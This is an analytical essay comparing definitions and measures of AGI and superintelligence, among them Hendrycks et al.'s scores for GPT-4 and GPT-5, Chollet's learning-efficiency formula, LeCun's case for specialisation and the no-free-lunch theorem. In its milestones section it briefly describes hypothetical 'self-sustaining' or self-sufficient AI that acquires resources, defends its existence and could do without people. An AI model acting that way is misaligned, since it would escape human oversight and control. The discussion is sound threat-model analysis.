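The grid helps show what people are disagreeing about. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at level 1 and the one in OpenAI's Charter at level 4, so someone who announces that AGI has arrived and someone who denies it may be talking about different levels. The researchers use a separate scale for autonomy, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because the owners of a very capable system can still choose to limit what it does on its own.

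The columns are much less definite than the rows. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks that make a system general, set the share it must pass or decide whether some tasks, such as learning, should be compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. "Most tasks" also depends on how one counts. A model that can draft contracts gains one point if drafting a contract is a single task, but dozens if every kind of contract is a separate task. Morris and colleagues suggest a "living benchmark", to which testers would keep adding tasks, but do not build one.

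The top row is also too broad. A system reaches it by outperforming every individual human, a far lower bar than the one Legg and his co-authors set in 2026, when they required an ASI to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together. The row has no upper limit, so it includes everything from a machine slightly better than the best person at each task to something close to AIXI.

Legg, Morris and a mostly new group of colleagues returned to the problem of measurement in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It proposes a three-stage procedure.

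1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that it cannot have seen in training and that an independent party has checked.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty, and report the ten results as a profile.

This scheme has no overall score, so nobody has to decide how much attention should count relative to memory. The earlier scheme compared systems with skilled adults, while this one compares them with anyone who has the equivalent of a high-school education. A system could be above the median of the second group in every faculty and still be well below the median professional at professional work. Nobody can yet carry out the full procedure. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests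 of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the profiles they publish are of hypothetical systems.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It also gives scores for real systems. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models.

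Hendrycks and colleagues start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by analysing which mental abilities tend to go together in people's test results. They take ten broad abilities from the theory, give each ten points, and divide those points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding other people's beliefs, one for planning and one for adapting to unstated rules. A grader checks which tasks the AI can do and adds up the points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

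| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The project website from Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores in August 2026. The newer score is more than a year old, so it doesn't show how well the best current models perform.

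GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories is the clearest case of jaggedness in the table. A typical task is to recall the name of someone introduced to the model the day before. Engineers can partly make up for the weakness by putting a long record of past events into the text the model reads each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it becomes expensive and breaks down over days or weeks of work. How much that matters is debatable, because an employer may not care whether an assistant remembers a client or reads a note about her, as long as it gets the name right.

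Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight to favour breadth, and they say other weights could be reasonable. The weights have a large effect on the score. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the total instead of three tenths, the same results would give GPT-5 a score of 68. Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the abilities are divided. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the ten come from a standard list of sixteen, minus six that are mostly physical or sensory, such as smell and touch. That list has one entry for storing and retrieving long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, which doubles its weight. Recombining the two would raise GPT-5's score to 61.

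The scores also have to be combined, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to a simple average because strength in one ability can make up for the total absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this objection. They note that a system with no long-term memory could score 90 and still be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the individual scores alongside the total.

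The ten abilities do not include acting without supervision. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, praises the precision of the "well-educated adult" but notes that the definition leaves open whether performing when prompted is enough. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier schemes, including this one, lack a solid comparison with real people. For superintelligence, the main limitation is that scores are capped. GPT-5 already scores ten out of ten for mathematics, and a successor that settled a famous conjecture would score the same.

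### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, a French computer scientist, thinks all such tests measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he separates skill, which is what a system can do, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize's guide to the tests that grew out of his paper, says a company can "buy" skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. A high score then shows how much the developers put in, and may show little about how the system would cope with something they had not foreseen. ARC Prize therefore defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as humans do.

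Chollet's formula is long, but he summarises what each task contributes as the expected value of:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Skill is how well the system ends up performing.
- Generalisation difficulty, between 0 and 1, is how much of a good solution is still missing when one has the system's starting state and the simplest perfect answer to the practice examples.
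- Priors are the relevant information that the system had at the start.
- Experience is the relevant new information that it received while practising.

Suppose two learners reach a skill of 1 on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both. Both have priors of 0.1, but the first needs 0.1 of experience and the second needs 0.7. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the first learner a score of 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2, and the second a score of 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. By this measure, the first learner is four times as intelligent on this task, although both perform it equally well after learning it. A system that already knew how to do the task would score poorly because it had almost nothing left to learn.

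Chollet's final figure is an average over a chosen set of tasks, with each task's contribution multiplied by the task's value. He says these values are subjective. Someone interested in human-like intelligence, for example, would put a high value on tasks that matter to people and none on the rest. Like Legg and Hutter, he measures information by the length of the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the figure exactly. He hoped only that it would give research a useful "North Star", and did not offer it as the one true definition.

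It has done that better than most definitions, since it led to a series of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. But it is a narrow account of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to efficient learning, while granting that efficient learning is one sign of it. Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, was harsher about the puzzles, saying in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that there was nothing general about them. The definition also has little to do with consequences. A model that learned inefficiently, from more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, might still take over most office work and put people out of their jobs.

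ARC Prize also uses a simpler definition, which appears in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*: AGI has arrived when people can no longer come up with problems that humans can solve and AI cannot. This definition needs no weights, because a single counterexample shows that a system falls short. But one odd puzzle could also disqualify a machine that surpassed people at everything else.

### Milestones with consequences

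Toner's own suggestion is to ask why anyone wanted the word. People often say "AGI" when they mean that the world will change abruptly at some point, and she would have them name the development that they expect to change it. Her examples include:

- fully automated AI research, which could start an intelligence explosion;
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent mass unemployment, presumably because displaced workers would find that AI could learn their next job as well;
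- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else, and so could do without them.

Hendrycks and colleagues have similar categories and distinguish them from AGI. "Recursive AI" could carry out all AI research and development and produce markedly better systems without human input. "Replacement AI" would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. "Self-sustaining AI" could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Milestones also need careful wording, because this last category is looser than Toner's self-sufficient AI. A program that earned money online and rented its own servers might qualify as self-sustaining, but it would stop running if power station staff stopped working.

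Because AI is much better at some tasks than others, these milestones could arrive in almost any order. A system might automate AI research, which people do mostly at computers, long before any machine could run a chip factory. Someone worried about unemployment should therefore watch for different events than someone worried about losing control to machines, and a single date for "AGI" would be of little use to either.

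OpenAI has set dates for two steps towards the first milestone. In October 2025 Altman said the company was on course for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028, as Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It described the intern-level assistant as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

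OpenAI supported this with data on its own research staff. By mid-August they were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day. Those figures measure how much the staff use the agents, and only indirectly how much the agents achieve. A more direct measure, the success rate on researchers' tasks, generally rose between January and July, according to an AI classifier that checked outcomes where it could. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents did.

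An update in November showed more uneven results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

OpenAI probably met the target as it was worded. Interns work under direction, so a system can need help and still count as one. But the announcement gives no minimum success rate for meeting the target, and the tasks in its figure on interventions are much shorter than "a few days". Outsiders can check that OpenAI set a date and a description in advance, which is more than they can check for most claims about AGI, but they have to take its measurement on trust.

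For the second target, now March 2028, OpenAI currently describes an AI researcher that "can work under human supervision". Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans* describes it as generating research questions and running experiments with less supervision than today. That would be remarkable, but it would not be Recursive AI, which needs no human input, so OpenAI could hit its target on time without reaching Toner's first milestone.

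### Whether milestones change the subject

Somebody who wants to know when machines will be as intelligent as people may feel that a list of milestones doesn't answer the question. The Turing test is a precedent. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a judge should try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with both, and for decades people treated this as the great test of AI. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that the popular version of the test went "whooshing by" and that not much about the world changed. Morris and colleagues add that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool. Machines had passed it, but hardly anyone thought this made them as intelligent as people.

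The same could happen to the newer tests. Human abilities tend to go together, so a person's good result on one test is evidence of other abilities. Someone who passes the bar exam, for example, probably has other skills a lawyer needs. That inference is weak for a system with jagged abilities. David Rein of the evaluation group METR told Science News that there are few guarantees that a pass on such an exam will carry over to messy, real-world conditions. A machine might score 100 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues and still be unable to run a small shop for a month.

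The objection is weaker against milestones that name the outcome itself. If machines ran the mines, power stations and chip factories for years with no people involved, they would clearly be self-sufficient in the intended sense. Somebody might still deny that they were intelligent or conscious, but this would not change what they could do to us. People who used "AGI" as shorthand for such an event can refer to the milestone instead and avoid a confusing term. For people who wanted to build a mind, however, self-sufficiency is a different goal. Toner lists AI consciousness as a further milestone for them, though there is no agreed test for it.

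Outcomes arrive late, so a government that waited until AI was running the power stations would have missed its chance to decide whether to allow that. Earlier signs, such as success rates on research tasks, leave time to act but have the same problem as the Turing test, because a system can show the sign without the outcome following. The sign may also become another slogan. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI's September announcement mentioned repeatedly, seemed to be the company's "new AGI".

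Milestones also replace "AGI" more easily than they replace "superintelligence". An AI company might automate its research by running a million copies of a merely competent researcher, and no single copy need surpass a good human one. For the far end of the scale, Toner, drawing on the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, suggests events nobody could miss, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year, or probes leaving for other stars at close to the speed of light. But these events measure what a civilisation can do with matter and energy, so they are better tests of Hogarth's God-like AI than of Bostrom's superintelligence, which requires only ability.

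## The case that general intelligence is a confused idea

Toner would retire the word "AGI" because it has become too vague. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving his research post at Meta, went further in December 2025 and called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues argued in full, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), that humans are specialists, that every popular definition of AGI is defective, and that the field needs a different goal.

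LeCun and Hassabis held similar views of how capable AI systems were. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said existing systems were "nowhere near" it. They disagreed about whether "human-level" and "general" are related.

### Human beings as specialists

Calling human intelligence general can mean that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as plan a journey, thread a needle and follow an argument, or that people can train for almost anything, so that some become surgeons and others plumbers. Goldfeder and colleagues think both ideas are circular, because both involve defining generality by the tasks people do and then treating people as the model of it.

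Goldfeder and colleagues explain our abilities by evolution. Walking across a cluttered room feels easier to us than playing chess, but engineers found chess much easier to automate. Our ancestors had to move about to survive but did not have to play chess, so we are superb at walking and poor at chess without noticing either. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is not good at chess compared with the best computers, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. We admire him because the rest of us are worse. LeCun attributes our weakness at chess to human memory, which cannot hold enough of the possible lines of play.

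This is a good argument about how well people perform, but a weak one about how general their intelligence is. The program that beats Carlsen can do nothing else, while he learned chess with the same brain that he uses to cook and hold a conversation. Hassabis made a similar reply, saying he found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. To show that people are narrow, LeCun needs tasks that they can barely learn. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which is a better example, although some blind people do learn to find their way by clicking their tongues, if far less well than bats.

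If every creature is a specialist, there may be no single scale of intelligence for a machine to move up. *Superintelligence is a free lunch* uses "deistic" for the picture of one scale running from mice to Einstein to a near-omniscient AI, and contrasts it with an evolutionary picture. But superintelligence doesn't require a single scale, because a machine that beat people at virtually everything they do would be ahead of them however one ranked a bat against a mouse.

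### Three tests for a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition of the field's goal must pass three tests.

- It must be feasible, so theory must not rule it out.
- It must be internally consistent. In particular, a definition that claims to be general must really be general.
- It must be assessable, with a clear measure of progress and clear steps along the way.

They then go through the best-known definitions and find that each fails at least one. These are three of their verdicts:

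| Definition | Test it fails | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | feasible | no machine with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult | consistent | human thinking is not general, and the goal is needlessly narrow |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | assessable | testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

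The Charter's sentence also appears in another row of their table, where they attribute it to Morris and colleagues and say it fails for inconsistency. They note that some definitions fail for several reasons and that they list only one, but giving different reasons for the same sentence suggests that their sorting is fairly loose.

The consistency test is mostly a test of word choice. A general store does not sell everything and a general practitioner cannot treat every disease, but nobody finds those names incoherent. Hendrycks and colleagues list the abilities they mean. If they replaced "general" with "as broad as an educated adult", their test of those abilities would not change. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this objection and answer that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its end goal. They say researchers who believe that people are general will settle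 for imitating people. That is a fair warning against choosing too small a target, but a small target can still be coherent.

Others think the idea is clear enough to apply to current AI. In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues from computer science and linguistics, wrote in *Nature* that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the *Nature* article as a sign of the confusion.

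### The no-free-lunch theorem

The argument that true generality is not feasible rests largely on several versions of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. They showed that every method does equally well on average across all possible problems of some type, if every problem counts equally.

To see why, suppose the sky each day is either blue (B) or green (G). A learner sees the sky on two days and has to guess its color on the third. There are eight possible three-day histories, and each rule below guesses the third day correctly in four of them.

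| Rule for day three | Histories it gets right | Success if all eight are equally likely | Success if steady skies are likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as day two | BBB, BGG, GBB, GGG | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite of day two | BBG, BGB, GBG, GGB | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Always blue | BBB, BGB, GBB, GGB | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the third column, seeing two blue days doesn't help the learner predict the third, because BBB and BBG are equally likely. The last column gives the two steady histories, BBB and GGG, a probability of 1/4 each and the other six 1/12 each. BBB is now three times as likely as BBG, so the rule that expects the past to continue comes out ahead.

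The theorem is true, but it depends on weighting all possible functions equally, and in a world where that assumption held, people couldn't learn anything either. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) notes that equal weighting also puts the vast majority of the weight on nearly random functions.

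The theorem doesn't apply to the Legg-Hutter score because the score weights environments unequally. Legg and Hutter said in 2007 that a different theorem might limit how well computable agents could score, but Leike and Hutter's later proof about such agents removes that concern in principle.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found good evidence that many real problems are simple in the right way. They rearranged tables of data about airline delays and clicks on web pages into images, and fed them to neural networks designed for pictures. Although the images showed nothing recognizable, the networks fitted the correct answers more readily than random ones, and the researchers could prove limits on how badly the networks would do with new data. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned much higher probabilities to simple number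 sequences than to complicated ones, and even untrained models had some of the same bias. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that data from very different fields share a great deal of structure, and that one kind of learner can therefore serve many of them.

Wolpert rejects the main way each side uses his theorem. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that he never meant to recommend equal weights, but that showing the world to be uneven does not show which method suits it. Without some assumption about the world, one cannot even justify picking the method that did best in past trials over the one that did worst. In his view, people who try to refute the theorem by favouring short programs are merely assuming a particular set of weights and then benefiting from that assumption. He is right about the logic, and Lattimore and Hutter call the advantage they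 proved "extremely weak". The case for broad learners has to come from experience of the world, as it does in the airline experiment.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that all search methods perform equally across a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if every reshuffling of a problem's answers gives another problem in the set. They think the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. For example, a hiker looking for the bottom of a valley relies on neighbouring points having similar heights, and shuffling those heights at random would produce a landscape unlike any real one.

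Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share falls to zero. This would be decisive only if every task needed its own share of energy, and a child who learns long multiplication can do infinitely many sums without learning each one separately. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but say it hurts when they compete for the same capacity. They also note that some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network. These are good reasons to build machines with specialised parts, but such a machine is still one system that does many things.

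The claim that still holds is about efficiency. With the same money and computing power, a program that only folds proteins will probably fold them better than one that also does other tasks. AlphaFold is their example of what such specialization can achieve. But a superintelligence only has to outperform people, not the best possible specialist program in every field. A generalist could be a little worse than AlphaFold at proteins and still be far better than any human chemist.

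Generality also comes in degrees. François Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky's example is a series of coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin bent to land heads that often, but poor for most others. An eighteenth-century rule, which estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2), adapts to any bent coin. After a couple of hundred tosses, it does about as well on the first coin as the rule made for that coin. A person is more general still, and will also notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Chollet had written that an octopus is specialised in being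 an octopus and a human in being human. Yudkowsky replied that the human's problem is much broader, and that this is why humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon.

A better objection would be that wide competence is possible but requires an impractical amount of resources. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the existing theorems uninteresting, since nobody needs a machine that does well in every environment, but raises the possibility that doing well in most of them is also very hard. Goldfeder and colleagues offer some support by noting that planning problems can become intractable in the worst case, though they add that planning is still possible in practice. Nobody has proved that the problems people care about require more resources than we could supply.

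### Brains as Turing machines

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in whatever it is learning about. But he says that brains and today's large AI models approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program given unlimited time and memory. He argues that their architecture could therefore, in theory, learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

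Goldfeder and colleagues do not think it is obvious that brains are like this, but they say it would not matter even if brains were. Real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. We feel general, they write, "because we can't perceive our blind spots, not because we lack them".

Hassabis's standard seems too easy to meet. A cheap laptop is an approximate Turing machine too, and in principle it could run whatever learning program a brain runs, though very slowly. But the standard that Goldfeder and colleagues apply is too severe. There are 2^1,048,576 possible rules for turning twenty yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer, and nearly all are so irregular that stating one takes about as much space as listing all 1,048,576 of its answers. People cannot learn these irregular rules and have never wanted to. Counting them as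 blind spots again gives every rule equal weight, as the no-free-lunch theorem does.

Most people use "generality" to mean something in between, the ability to learn a wide range of worthwhile things with a reasonable amount of resources. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Hassabis agrees, and their remaining disagreement is largely about what to call this ability.

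### The proposed substitute

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI, in place of AGI. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. It is measured by how fast it learns new skills. The researchers expect progress to come from systems that learn from unlabelled data and build world models, which are internal simulations that predict the results of actions.

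They say SAI avoids the problem of feasibility because it asks what a machine can learn, and not what it can already do. That cannot be the whole reason, since Wolpert's theorems are about learning in the first place. SAI escapes them because it covers only human tasks and useful ones. The same limit would rescue the definitions that they reject, and DeepMind's definition of ASI, with its tasks "of human interest and activity", already has it. (Taken literally, SAI is impossible for a sillier reason. A careful child plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can exceed her.)

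SAI passes the consistency test because it is not described as general. Yet a machine that could learn to beat people at anything they do would have greater breadth than any person. This seems to conflict with the advice that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry, unless the idea is that a single broad learner produces many specialists, as a medical school trains similar students to become surgeons and psychiatrists. In that case, the generality lies in what the system can learn rather than in what each specialist does, which is roughly how Hassabis described it.

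SAI's biggest problem is assessment. Suppose one system learns tax law in 2 days and operations planning in 40, while another needs 10 days for each. If the two skills count equally, the second system is faster, with an average of 10 days against 21. If tax law gets nine tenths of the weight, the first is faster, with 5.8 days against 10. The ranking depends on weights that someone has to choose. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined "utility" or said how to judge a task's importance. They mention economic value and social agreement as options, but leave the choice to others, calling it "largely orthogonal" to their argument.

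Which skills count as important depends on who is judging and by what measure. A vaccine for a disease of poor villages might rank low by market value and near the top in a popular vote. A company would pick the skills its customers pay for, and a defence ministry would pick very different ones. It is also unclear how far the filter reaches, since the proposal's summary refers to "anything important that we can do" while its formal definition covers any task. Testers would also have to allow for what a system already knew, as Chollet's formula does. Otherwise, a system that had already read the tax code would seem to learn it exceptionally fast. And the list of things to learn grows as endlessly as the list of things to do for which the proposal criticises OpenAI.

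Speed of learning may still be a better target than a fixed set of exams. But SAI is a version of superintelligence that emphasizes learning, and *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as expecting machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires outperforming humans only in virtually every domain, though by a wide margin. So although LeCun rejects the idea of "general" intelligence, he shares much of the labs' larger ambition.

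### Whether "super" means more than better equipment

Some critics question the "super" instead. They argue that the advantages usually cited for machines, which are speed, memory, tirelessness and the ability to run many copies that share what they learn, would improve the kind of thinking we already do rather than produce a new kind. They think "superintelligence" wrongly suggests a mind whose thoughts we could never follow, and they doubt that an answer nobody could explain to us, even with unlimited time, would deserve to be called intelligent. On this view, the likely dangers are familiar kinds of error made at enormous speed and scale, which engineers can study now.

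*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, meaning an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems using things like tools. The distinction is useful because a modern engineer can do things that a Roman engineer could not, and nobody attributes that to a better brain.

However, the standard definitions from Good, Bostrom and DeepMind are all based on how much better a machine performs, not on whether it has a new kind of mind. More computing equipment might therefore be enough to meet them. Ten thousand copies of a system that is only as good as a human expert, each working fifty times as fast as a person, would do 500,000 years of expert work in a year. DeepMind's comparison group, at its smallest, does 200,000 years of work in a decade. The copies would match that in under five months if they could divide up the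 job well. That is a big assumption, but it is about organisation and doesn't require any new form of thought.

A large enough difference in degree can also seem like a difference in kind to the less capable side. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517, who could not tell in advance that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure affects temperature. People in 1517 had brains like ours and could have learned the physics with patient teaching, so the critics are right that the design was explainable in principle. But an official who has to approve a machine's plan within days may not have time to learn the science behind it.

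More time does not always close the gap, either. A chimpanzee would not learn calculus even with a thousand years and an excellent tutor. No one knows whether a machine could ever be to us what we are to chimpanzees. Critics who rule it out have to assume that people already have every basic kind of thinking, and LeCun's argument about blind spots, if it is right, makes that assumption very hard to be sure of.

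## The case that the goal harms research and engineering

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should not have a single goal at all, whereas LeCun and his co-authors want to replace AGI with a better one. The paper uses "north-star goal" to mean one distant aim by which a whole field chooses its work. The sixteen researchers, two of whom work at Google, argue that aiming at AGI makes researchers worse at choosing what to study and at judging what they have found, though they do not claim that general machines are impossible. They describe six "traps", or recurring mistakes in setting goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes all of them worse.

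Much of this applies to superintelligence too, since they find similar disagreements behind that word. Some people in the industry also treat AGI as a waypoint, as Fletcher and Khan observe. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, told President Trump to expect AGI within his term, and added that AGI was not the goal because superintelligence would come after it. Margaret Mitchell, one of the sixteen, wondered what people thought Son was talking about, in an interview with Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*

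Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "illusion of consensus" for the trap in which people share a word and assume that they share an aim. OpenAI's Charter, for example, defines AGI by the work a system can do, but according to press reports the researchers cite, the company's agreement with Microsoft defined it as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A machine could meet either standard without meeting the other. The researchers want disagreement about AI's goals to be as open as it is in the study of fairness in algorithms, where people now widely accept that "fair" has several incompatible mathematical definitions and that choosing one means choosing between values.

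### Claims that no result could refute

Researchers sometimes make a claim so loosely that no experiment could count against it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this underspecification, and it is the main part of the trap they name "supercharging bad science". One of their examples is a 2022 article that cited a model's ability to link particular objects to a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". But imagination has no agreed test, so it is hard to say what result would have shown that the model lacked it.

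The team could easily write a stricter version of the claim. It could define imagination as the ability to describe how a room looks from the far side after seeing it only from the door. It could then test the model on a hundred rooms it had never seen, and announce beforehand that fewer than sixty correct descriptions would count against the claim. This version could be proved wrong, but it is much less exciting because it is only about rooms.

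*Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer et al., 2024) criticised a paper by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark on similar grounds. Gurnee and Tegmark had shown that one can read places' map positions from a language model's internal activity, but the vague term "world model" made it easy to claim more. A world model in LeCun's sense is supposed to predict the results of actions, whereas a model could store the position of Lyon without being able to predict anything that happens there.

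The term "AGI" makes such claims even harder to assess, because without an agreed definition nobody can show that a new result isn't progress toward it. Eryk Salvaggio, another of the sixteen, told Hendrix that this vagueness is useful because people can present all kinds of results as steps toward AGI.

Salvaggio also recalled the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied the builders of expert systems, an earlier kind of AI. She found that they asked "Does it work?" A scientist also wants to know whether it works for the reason predicted. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that AI researchers often explore freely and then write up what they found as though they had set out to confirm it. Suppose a team tries a worthless training method on twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about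 64%. If the team reports only that test, readers will see a confirmed hypothesis.

These are real faults, but it is less clear how much AGI has to do with them. Borhane Blili-Hamelin himself told Hendrix that every problem in this part of the paper exists independently of AGI. The paper argues that AGI makes them worse and gives examples, but it does not compare research framed around AGI with research that isn't. Some work on AGI also makes claims that can be refuted. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories, they specified the tasks, so anyone who got the model to pass them could prove the score wrong.

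### Value judgements presented as technical ones

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the word "intelligence", like "health", both describes something and says that it is good, because anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having. They call it a trap to present that decision as purely technical. One of their examples is the "universal intelligence" of Legg and Hutter, who wanted a measure independent of any culture or species.

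The example is only half convincing. The Legg-Hutter score counts success at any goal, kind or cruel, so it is about as neutral as a measure of ability can be. People make a value judgement when they propose to build whatever would score highest, since the formula contains no reason to want that. Researchers also make one when they narrow the tasks to those "of human interest" and have to say which humans they mean.

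Definitions based on economic value show the problem more clearly. Ben Mann's test for transformative AI requires agents to pass as workers in half of all jobs, weighted by pay. In an economy of ten care workers earning $30,000 each and three lawyers earning $100,000 each, both groups earn $300,000 in total. A machine that could replace only the lawyers would therefore meet the standard, although it could do just three of the thirteen jobs, or 23%. Neither measure counts unpaid work, such as a daughter's care for her father. Weighting by pay is sensible for forecasting economic growth, but using it to decide which machines would do people the most good amounts to treating better-paid work as more important.

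Researchers can avoid this problem by admitting that they have made a choice. Chollet calls the values he attaches to tasks subjective, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights would be reasonable. Neither had to abandon AGI to do so. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix he had been surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found "incredibly thoughtful".

### Generality debt

Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that save work now but create more later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues coined "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including handling many kinds of task, coping with data that the model did not see in training, accepting many kinds of input, and doing things that surprise people. Most papers that depend on the idea don't specify which meaning applies.

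The different meanings of "general" lead to different work. A team that wants its model to cover more kinds of task might teach it fifty more languages, which requires texts and native speakers. A team that wants its model to handle unfamiliar problems needs new puzzles and a way to make sure none of them leaked into the training data. If a laboratory asks only for "a more general model", it has not chosen between these, and the choice will be left to its staff or determined by its budget.

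The same thing happens in testing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite work by Saxon and others on "holistic" benchmarks, which are meant to measure a model's overall ability but in practice are bundles of unrelated small tests. Each test may measure its own task well, but the bundle may have little to do with what users need. For example, a lawyer who wants to know whether a model will spot a missing clause in a lease learns almost nothing from its average score on fifty such tests. The lawyer will probably have to test that, despite knowing much less than the developer about how the model works and being unable to change it.

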